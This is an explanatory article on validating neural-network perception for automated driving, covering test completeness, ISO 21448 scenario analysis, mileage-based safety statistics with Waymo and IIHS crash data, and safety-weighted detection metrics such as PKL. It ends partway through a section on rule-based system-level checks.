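# Validating learned perception in automated driving: test completeness, targeted tests and limits on behaviour

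## What is a learned perception component, and why is it hard to validate?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving. Perception is the part of the system that turns camera, lidar and radar signals into the description of the surroundings that the system needs before it can steer or brake. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, radar with radio waves.) Perception today relies mostly on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Engineers fit a network's behaviour to example data instead of writing it down as rules, and a part built this way is called a learned component. Learned components are hard to validate because much of the practice engineers have developed over decades for showing that a brake or a piece of written software is fit for the road relies on documents and program structure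 that a learned component does not have.

### From camera image to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car's camera produces an image, which is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A detection network turns the image into a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a score between 0 and 1, and the software drops boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into one person with a position and a velocity. A prediction module forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a trajectory, meaning a path and speed, that keeps clear of her, and the controller converts it into a brake command. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) presents this sequence of perception, prediction, planning and control as the classical modular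 pipeline.

Small delays near the start of the chain matter. At 50 km/h the car covers nearly 14 metres a second, so if the detector fails to report the pedestrian for half a second, the car is seven metres closer before the tracker has anything to follow. Engineers use the term "miss" for a real object that perception fails to report. If a pedestrian is missing from the planner's list, the car can hit them even when the planner works exactly as intended.

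Some developers have dropped the fixed interfaces between these stages and use an end-to-end model, a single learned model that maps sensor data to a driving path. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to a mismatch inside the pipeline, where engineers tune perception for detection scores that may have little to do with good planning. One early method, used as an example in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), takes an image, some measurements and a high-level command, and outputs the driving action directly. Other models also learn side tasks such as object detection or depth estimation, so the term "end-to-end" covers rather different designs.

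In a modular system, a tester can compare the list of detected pedestrians with the people who were actually there. A model that goes straight from image to action outputs only steering and braking commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this lack of interpretability as a significant drawback of the design, which has fewer parts than a modular one. The model can also be trained to output a list as a side task, but nothing guarantees that its driving commands depend on that list.

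### What makes written software testable

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specified system is fit for its use. Suppose a specification requires a detector to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians within 50 metres on an agreed set of test images. A detector that reaches that figure is verified, but it may still be unfit for use if the test set contains nobody in a wheelchair, or if the car will drive on roads where it needs 70 metres to stop.

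Ordinary software supports both kinds of checking. For example, an emergency-braking rule might be to brake if the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds and the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. The rule implements a written requirement, so a tester can tell a right output from a wrong one. Its two conditions can each be true or false, which makes four combinations, and a tool can measure coverage, the share of those combinations that the tests have exercised. A colleague can read the line and ask why the threshold is 1.5 seconds and not 2. If somebody changes it to 2, the version-control system, which stores every revision of the code, shows which line changed and who changed it.

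A learned component is instead trained on examples. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, people draw a box around each object in a large collection of images and label it, and an algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network to reduce a "loss function". This function measures the network's errors on those images, including missed objects, confused classes and misjudged positions. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct output on the next image from the road.

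Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use a network and let training examples take the place of a detailed written specification. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists this substitution among the specific challenges for safety assurance. No one can photograph every combination of street, weather, clothing and posture, so the National Academies conclude that a specification of this kind will always be incomplete. It can also be wrong, because an annotator who forgets to draw a box around an object has in effect specified an empty road. It also contains regularities that nobody intended. In one case the National Academies recount, engineers discovered that a system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

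Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a learned component has been tested, because a typical detection network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. One photograph of an empty car park therefore runs nearly all the code, and a tool that counts executed lines will report near-complete coverage. The table in the wiki page *Open issues of validating AI components* has the entry "no structure" for coverage and "no code to review" for code review. Reviewers can open the file of fitted numbers, but they cannot find in it what causes errors in detecting cyclists at dusk.

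Engineers can easily store each version of a network and its data. But if they add ten thousand night images and train the network again, every number in it may change, and there is no list of changed lines to show that only night driving is affected. They therefore can't assume that the new version would pass the daytime tests that the old version passed.

On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, a 5 per cent error rate is excellent for a neural network, while the National Academies cite failure rates below 10⁻⁹ as what existing software safety practice makes possible for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because a car gets many images of the same pedestrian and often has radar or lidar as well, so a single misread image is not a vehicle failure. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one image, it will probably miss her in the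 next. Extra images therefore reduce the risk much less than they would if the errors were independent, in which case five chances to detect her, each with a 5 per cent failure rate, would all fail only about three times in ten million.

### Why one test does not stand for many

Testers don't need to test a car's brakes at every speed. Once the brakes engage, a car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is its deceleration. At 8 metres per second squared, that is about 17 metres from 60 km/h and 12 metres from 50 km/h. Because this distance increases with speed, a car that stops in time from 60 km/h will also stop in time from 50 km/h on the same road.

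*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review in the journal *Electronics*, attributes this reduction in testing to two properties of physical systems, continuity and monotonicity. Continuity means a small change in conditions typically produces a small change in the result. Monotonicity means the result moves in one direction as a condition increases. When both hold, testers can find the critical speed and skip all lower speeds.

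According to the review, software in general lacks both properties, not just neural networks. A program may do one thing at 49 km/h and something unrelated at 50 because a programmer wrote an "if". A tester can find that "if" in the code and test on either side of it. A network also has boundaries at which its output flips, but no one can locate them by inspecting the network. If testers rerun the pedestrian scene at 50 km/h instead of 60, the camera takes its images from slightly different places, so the woman appears at different sizes and against different parts of the background. A detector that found her in the faster run may therefore miss her in the slower one, even though the slower run is easier for the brakes.

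Anyone who trusts a network between its tested inputs is therefore assuming that an input between training examples should get an output between their labels. The National Academies describe this assumption as a form of smoothness. It can fail badly. A small, deliberately computed change to a photograph of a school bus, invisible to the eye, made the image network AlexNet classify the bus as an ostrich. Because the change was deliberate, the example doesn't show how often such jumps occur in ordinary driving, but it does show that smoothness doesn't always hold. The meaning of "between" is also unclear, because a one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and among points with that many coordinates, every image is far from every other.

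### Operating conditions, triggers and unknown scenarios

If passing one test case does not show that the component will pass similar ones, testers at least need to know which cases matter. They start from the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. An ODD such as "motorways, by day, in good weather" limits where and when the vehicle may operate, but it does not list the inputs the component will receive. Even on a motorway on a clear day, the vehicle may encounter another vehicle or a piece of debris of a kind that no training image contained.

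The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), deals with this situation. It complements the older ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error, by covering hazards that arise without any such fault.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the two analyses reach different results. They took a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver release the steering wheel on suitable roads, and asked what happens if perception wrongly judges a road to be suitable. Their fault analysis gave this event the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Their analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that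 could cause severe injuries. This is a desk exercise by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm and uses no crash data, but it shows a circular dependency. The system uses learned perception to decide whether it is inside its ODD, so perception errors can also make it misjudge that boundary.

A weakness of this sort can stay hidden for a long time, until a circumstance called a triggering condition turns it into hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle at that moment. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a simpler example, a cruise-control radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but when there is a slower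 vehicle ahead on a curve, the radar contributes to a hazard even though it has not malfunctioned. Driving on straight roads would not reveal this weakness, however many kilometres were covered.

ISO sorts the underlying weaknesses into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's low accuracy. The two can be hard to separate in learned components. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs because the training set contained none, the problem could be described as an incomplete specification or as poor performance. The fix still depends on the cause, because a larger network would not make up for the missing examples.

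ISO 21448 then divides scenarios, meaning short traffic episodes described by their road, actors, movements and conditions, into four areas.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Keep evidence that it remains so |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Improve the system or restrict its use, to move the scenario to area 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Search, to move the scenario to area 2; argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |
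| 4 | No | No | Nothing directly, though searches will turn up many of these |

Area 3 is the main difficulty because nobody can list the scenarios in it. A scenario leaves the area as soon as someone finds it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as still requiring developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion they have set. That criterion may be a maximum accident rate taken from traffic statistics, and confirming a low rate by driving alone requires enormous distances. Retraining adds a further difficulty, since a new version of the network may fail in a scenario that was in area 1 because the old version handled it safely.

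These problems create uncertainty about the safety evidence as well as about the vehicle. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments, the reasoning that leads from test results to a claim of safety (written out in full, a safety case). A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians in a night-time test set supports the claim "safe at night" only if the requirement was the right one and the test images resemble the nights when the car will drive. When the road differs from the data, which engineers call distribution shift, the 99 per cent may no longer apply. The National Academies add that developers cannot check some of these assumptions before deployment, notably that the data vary in all the ways novel objects will. Burton and his colleagues expect that extending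 conventional safety methods and combining them in one framework will partly close the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

Engineers who want to put such a vehicle on the road have three jobs. They have to measure how complete their tests are against the network or the ODD, because measuring by lines of code no longer works. They have to search deliberately for the hazardous scenarios in area 3 instead of waiting to meet them in traffic. And because any search will miss some, they have to limit what the vehicle can do when its perception is wrong.

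## How much driving would it take to prove safety by statistics alone?

A developer can show that a vehicle has few enough minor crashes by driving it enough miles on the road and counting them, without doing any of the three jobs or understanding the network. This method mostly fails for deaths, which are so rare per mile in ordinary traffic that even a vehicle worse than a human driver can go a very long way without killing anyone.

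### Miles without a failure

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very nearly e^(−*pn*). If the true rate were *p* or worse, a clean record of *n* miles would turn up with a probability of at most e^(−*pn*). A tester who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *p* has to push that probability down to 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

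*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/*p* miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below one per thousand miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this to American roads, where traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the distance cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that standard as proof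 of a car's safety. If one death occurs during the test, 95 per cent confidence requires about 435 million miles.

Comparing two rates takes far more driving. Suppose the vehicle's true rate is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, 20 per cent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the vehicle about 43. That difference of 11 is only just large enough to pass the usual 95 per cent test, because a count that averages 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance alone. A fleet this good would therefore fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 per cent chance of passing requires 11 billion miles. The distance required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rates, so an improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

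| Aim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

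The number of years in these calculations depends on fleet size. In Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post that reproduces an exchange between safety engineers, Derek Jones objects that the figure of 100 cars is arbitrary. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking a different question: how to justify letting a vehicle into mass operation. He points out that a developer with 100,000 driverless cars on the road has already made that decision.

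### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the vehicle and driving conditions stay the same and failures occur independently of each other. Strigini defends it as a best case, because a claim that fails even under these assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

Developers update their software often. Chambers argues that any change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates a safety claim based on operating hours. That seems too strong, since a small update to a good system probably leaves most of it good. But someone still has to argue how much of the old record applies to the new version, which is hard to do for a retrained network. Freezing the software is hardly practical either. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. It had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according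 to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and 271 million by the end of June, according to Waymo. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, one frozen release would need about 16 months to collect 275 million miles.

A new city changes the driving conditions. In the human benchmarks that Waymo uses, drivers in San Francisco are in injury crashes more than three times as often per mile as drivers in Phoenix. A fleet's crash rate could therefore rise if it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, even if its software stayed the same. Waymo also notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

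Failures in a fleet can also cluster, because every car runs the same network. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a district, dozens of cars may meet the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. Ten crashes from one such evening are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a calculation that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its result.

### Many hazards, each very rare

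A developer who keeps driving can at least fix what goes wrong. How much this helps depends on how the risk is spread across hazards.

Suppose two vehicles each have a dangerous failure about once every 100,000 miles. The first has ten different weaknesses, each causing a failure once per million miles. The second has 100,000 weaknesses, each causing a failure once per 10 billion miles. After a million miles both have failed about ten times, so their records look alike. If engineers then perfectly fix every weakness they have seen, they will probably have fixed six or seven of the ten in the first vehicle, removing about 63 per cent of the risk. In the second they will have fixed about ten of the 100,000, and 99.99 per cent of the risk will remain.

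In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that driving on public roads resembles the second vehicle. He describes the distribution of rare events as heavy-tailed: each event is so unlikely that the training data probably lack it, but there are so many that together they pose a substantial risk. Many are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A system may not learn this difference even from training data with thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs.

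Koopman adds that retraining on a known case sometimes fails to fix it. He suspects end-to-end learning makes this worse, though he labels that speculation. His essay does not estimate how heavy the tail is. Statistical methods can estimate how many scenario types remain unseen, and importance sampling can make rare failures more frequent in simulation, then correct the estimated failure rate to compensate. Both require assumptions about situations nobody has observed.

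Robotaxi companies already use people to help with rare situations. When a car's confidence is low, it contacts a remote assistant, who may have to tell it, for example, whether a light is red. Koopman therefore regards today's services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. This approach depends on the car detecting when it needs help, but learned components tend to be overconfident in situations that their training didn't cover.

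### What the fleet record shows

Waymo publishes crash comparisons for its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts the crashes it must report to the federal road-safety regulator, regardless of fault. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The expected counts below are the crashes average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences, and the ranges come from applying the exact Poisson method to them, treating the human rate as known.

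| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges account only for chance. For the injury row, Waymo raised the crash count for human drivers to reflect a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The conclusion would still hold, but this kind of uncertainty is larger than the statistical uncertainty.

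Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Their injury rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

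The rate rests on only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, but that is enough to show a reduction of roughly 60 to 76 per cent, allowing for chance. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 50 million miles is tiny beside the 222 billion human miles in the comparison. That objection is mistaken because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group.

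Other criticisms have more force:

- Waymo drove on no freeways during the study, and these account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.
- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8 per cent for humans, according to Jacobs. Slower streets mean milder crashes whatever the software does.
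- Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.
- The average human driver may be drunk, or in an old car without automatic braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that beating this average mainly demonstrates automatic braking. Insurance data suggest otherwise. Over 25.3 million miles, bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all drivers and still 90 per cent below those of drivers in the newest cars, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re did that work together with Waymo, so it is not independent.

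The IIHS results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. That is plausible, because California police records miss many crashes without injuries, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

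On this evidence, Waymo's service has fewer injury and airbag crashes than average local drivers on the surface streets where it operates, and none of these objections seems large enough to account for the difference. The combined result for serious injuries is strong, but it depends on three crashes and is weak evidence about any one city. Waymo's table shows a 100 per cent reduction in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

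Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to tell from deaths whether its fleet is better than average, because at the national rate we would expect only about three deaths over that distance. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes one unchanging vehicle with no deaths, while Waymo's combines years of software releases. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

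None of this transfers to other companies, because they don't have to publish their mileage and so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, which shows how their crashes differ from human ones but not how often they happen. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data.

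The record also covers the whole service, including several kinds of sensor, a planner, chosen streets and remote assistants. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians where average drivers would have had 93, but these figures do not show how often its cameras missed a pedestrian whom the lidar then found, or how often a miss did no harm because the car was going slowly. They also cannot establish that the next version of the network is safe. Waymo uses the figures as a check after release and bases the release decision on a separate safety case. A service with a low average crash rate can still have a specific defect serious enough for a recall.

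### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's clean-record formula uses no information about the vehicle except its mileage. Strigini finds this unrealistic, because every developer has a good deal of evidence from design and testing before putting a vehicle on the road. He and his colleagues ask how much a period of safe driving should add to the confidence an assessor already has. They use Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it as evidence arrives.

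The difficulty is choosing the prior, since an optimistic one can produce any answer. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking the assessor for very little and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor will say only that, with probability *θ*, the fatality rate is at or below some engineering goal *ε*, which is well under the limit *p*. The least favourable prior that fits this statement puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the remainder just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the rate is within the limit is then at least

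*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

If *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 76 million death-free miles, just over a quarter of 275 million, to become 95 per cent sure. Reaching 95 per cent takes no driving for an assessor who starts there, about 300 million death-free miles for one who starts at 50 per cent, and more than 520 million for one who starts at 10 per cent.

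So the prior does reduce the driving needed, but most of the final confidence comes from the prior itself. Strigini and his colleague Bev Littlewood made the same point about airliners in 1993. For a claim of one accident in a billion hours, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' prior confidence, and the other evidence was too weak to justify the claim.

The 90 per cent therefore needs evidence other than the miles that the formula counts. The record of an earlier release helps only to the extent that the new release and its roads resemble the old ones. Engineers can justify confidence in a new brake with known physics and decades of similar brakes, but for a newly trained perception network they have to rely on tests and the vehicle's other safeguards. Someone also has to show that the tests covered the errors that could hurt people.

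## Which perception errors matter for safety?

Most detector errors do not change what the car should do. Missing a distant parked car is usually harmless, but a child missed at the kerb can be killed. Both count as one missed object in the usual test scores. Testers therefore need to decide what counts as an error, and then find a way to tell harmful errors from harmless ones.

### Deciding what counts as an error

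Every test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. For a written braking rule, the requirement defines the correct output. For a detector, someone would have to specify for every image which objects it must report, how precisely and by when. Nobody can do this, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. In *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, Hoss (2023) considers it likely impossible to specify in advance everything that safe driving on public roads requires of perception.

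Testers compare the detector's list of objects with a reference list, usually labelled by hand, and they have to choose the rules for the comparison. Hoss gives the example of a detector that reports only the rear end of a truck. The reported box differs so much from the labelled one that, under common rules, the result counts as two errors, a missed truck and a false detection, even though the rear end is the part that matters to a car behind it. A cyclist who disappears behind a truck may or may not count as a miss, depending on whether the tester expects the system to remember him. If the tester leaves out everyone far from the road, the test also leaves out a pedestrian running towards the junction. Two laboratories can make these choices differently, for good reasons, and report different miss rates for the same detector.

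Safety standards leave most of this question open. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for at least the rates of misses and false detections but does not prescribe how to measure them. Metamorphic relations avoid part of the problem because they require only that the outputs for two related images be consistent.

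### What the standard scores measure

The most common matching rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car ahead is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 1 metre too far away. Seen from above, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual thresholds as 0.5 and 0.7, so this box would be a hit at 0.5 and a miss at 0.7. A box 1 metre too near would also score 0.6, although it would make the automated car brake early instead of late.

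Once the boxes are matched, precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Take a test set with four pedestrians, for which the detector outputs five boxes:

| Detector's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the software keeps boxes that score above 0.5, three of the four boxes it keeps are correct and it finds three of the four pedestrians, so precision and recall are both 75 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 100 per cent but lowers recall to 50 per cent. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. In this example, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, 0.75 for recall between 0.5 and 0.75, and zero beyond that, so average precision is 0.5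 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this value over all object classes.

The result would be 0.69 whether the fourth pedestrian was a child at the kerb or an adult behind a fence 60 metres away. Because mAP gives each class equal weight, a single miss counts for more in a class with few examples, but that extra weight depends on how rare the class is in the data, not on how dangerous the miss is.

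Many researchers use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Half of the score is mAP, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, heading and other properties of the matched boxes. NDS is more informative than mAP alone, but it still averages over objects regardless of whether the car was about to hit them.

### Working back from the brakes

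Developers can also derive requirements for perception from the distance the car needs to stop. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would have demanded during the miss. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a car with speed *v* and reaction time *t* must brake at

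*a* = *v*² / 2(*R* − *vt*)

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If she then stands still, and the reaction time is the 0.3 seconds that Kaul and colleagues use, how hard the car must brake depends on how long the detector takes to report her.

| Delay before the first report | Distance left | Braking needed (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
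| None | 40 m | 2.7 |
| 1 second | 26 m | 4.4 |
| 1.5 seconds | 19 m | 6.4 |
| 2 seconds | 12 m | 12, more than the tyres can deliver |

To keep braking below 6 metres per second squared, the car must detect the pedestrian by the time she is 20 metres away, about 1.4 seconds after she steps out. At 100 km/h the distance is 73 metres, so a detector that is good enough for a town may be unfit for a country road. Perception must also locate her accurately. A car that plans to stop 1 metre short of her will hit her if perception places her 2 metres too far away.

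This gives testers a distance, a deadline and a tolerance, most of what the oracle lacked, but only for one simple situation. Moving traffic requires further assumptions about what other road users will do, which safe-distance formulas supply. The developer also needs a target accident rate to work out how often perception may miss the deadline.

### Weighting errors by their danger

Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to three detection systems on recordings from two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. Many of the rest were probably harmless too. The braking measure does not account for lanes, so about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical in nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors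 worth a closer look, not to certify a system.

Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply two factors for each object. The first is close to 1 when a collision is a second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. The second estimates how badly the collision would injure someone. The worst miss in a scene then counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, so that a large number of easy detections does not mask it.

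Such weights contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. For pedestrians, the injury factor comes from accident statistics and rises with age. In a collision at 50 km/h, the published formulas give a severity of about 0.72 for a 70-year-old and 0.50 for a child of eight. These values are reasonable as forecasts of injury, but using them as weights makes failing to detect the child a less serious error than failing to detect the 70-year-old, and few people would choose that ranking.

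A safety score is useful only if it predicts crashes better than the standard scores. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulation. Their score checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the car and is no farther away than the real object. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS combined with their score. This suggests that a simple geometric rule captures much of what matters for safety, but they designed the score themselves, so independent replication would be useful.

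*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a metric that penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible, and cautions that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

### Asking whether the path changes

Instead of choosing weights by hand, testers can run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced this idea. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and a list of objects. The network outputs a probability for each position. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far the probabilities *Q* based on the detector's list depart from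 the probabilities *P* based on the true list:

sum over positions of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

PKL adds this up over the four seconds, and a perfect detector scores zero.

A simplified example has only two positions, "stopped" and "driving on". With a child in the road, the planner assigns them probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. If the detector misses the child, the probabilities become 5 and 95 per cent, and the divergence is 2.4. If it misses a distant parked car instead, they might become 89 and 11 per cent, with a divergence of 0.0005.

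Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied which ones. NDS hardly changed, while PKL penalised the loss of near and fast vehicles more heavily. They also chose 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses. This evidence is modest because the errors were artificial and the comments suggested that some workers had misunderstood the task.

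*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) points out that how much the car's path changes does not measure how harmful an error is. If the detector reports a traffic cone that isn't there, the car may make a long but harmless detour. If it misplaces a real cone, the car may swerve only slightly and hit it. The two-position example shows the same problem. When the road is clear and the detector reports a child, the probabilities change from 5 and 95 per cent to 90 and 10, and the divergence is 2.0, so PKL rates a needless stop almost as badly as running over a child.

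Li and Yang propose measuring perception errors in units of the planner's own cost function, which might, for example, assign 10 points to hitting a cone and 5 to braking hard. This distinguishes harmful errors from those that only change the car's plan, but it requires a planner with explicit costs, and a network trained to imitate drivers has none.

Every planner-centred score also depends on the planner. A car that passes cyclists with 2 metres to spare can tolerate a position error that would cause a crash in a car that leaves half a metre. *PEM* (2023) concludes that no perception metric carries over easily to an arbitrary driving policy. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the simulator CARLA. It found that NDS predicted driving performance better than average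 precision did, and it advised against relying on planner-centred metrics alone. A developer would probably do best to run its own planner and keep the plain counts of misses beside the result.

### Counting the driving rules that errors break

A stricter test lets the car act on the faulty perception and checks whether it then breaks a rule, such as keeping clear of other vehicles. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class, to compute the probability that the car satisfies a formally written rule. Its example involves a pedestrian on the pavement.

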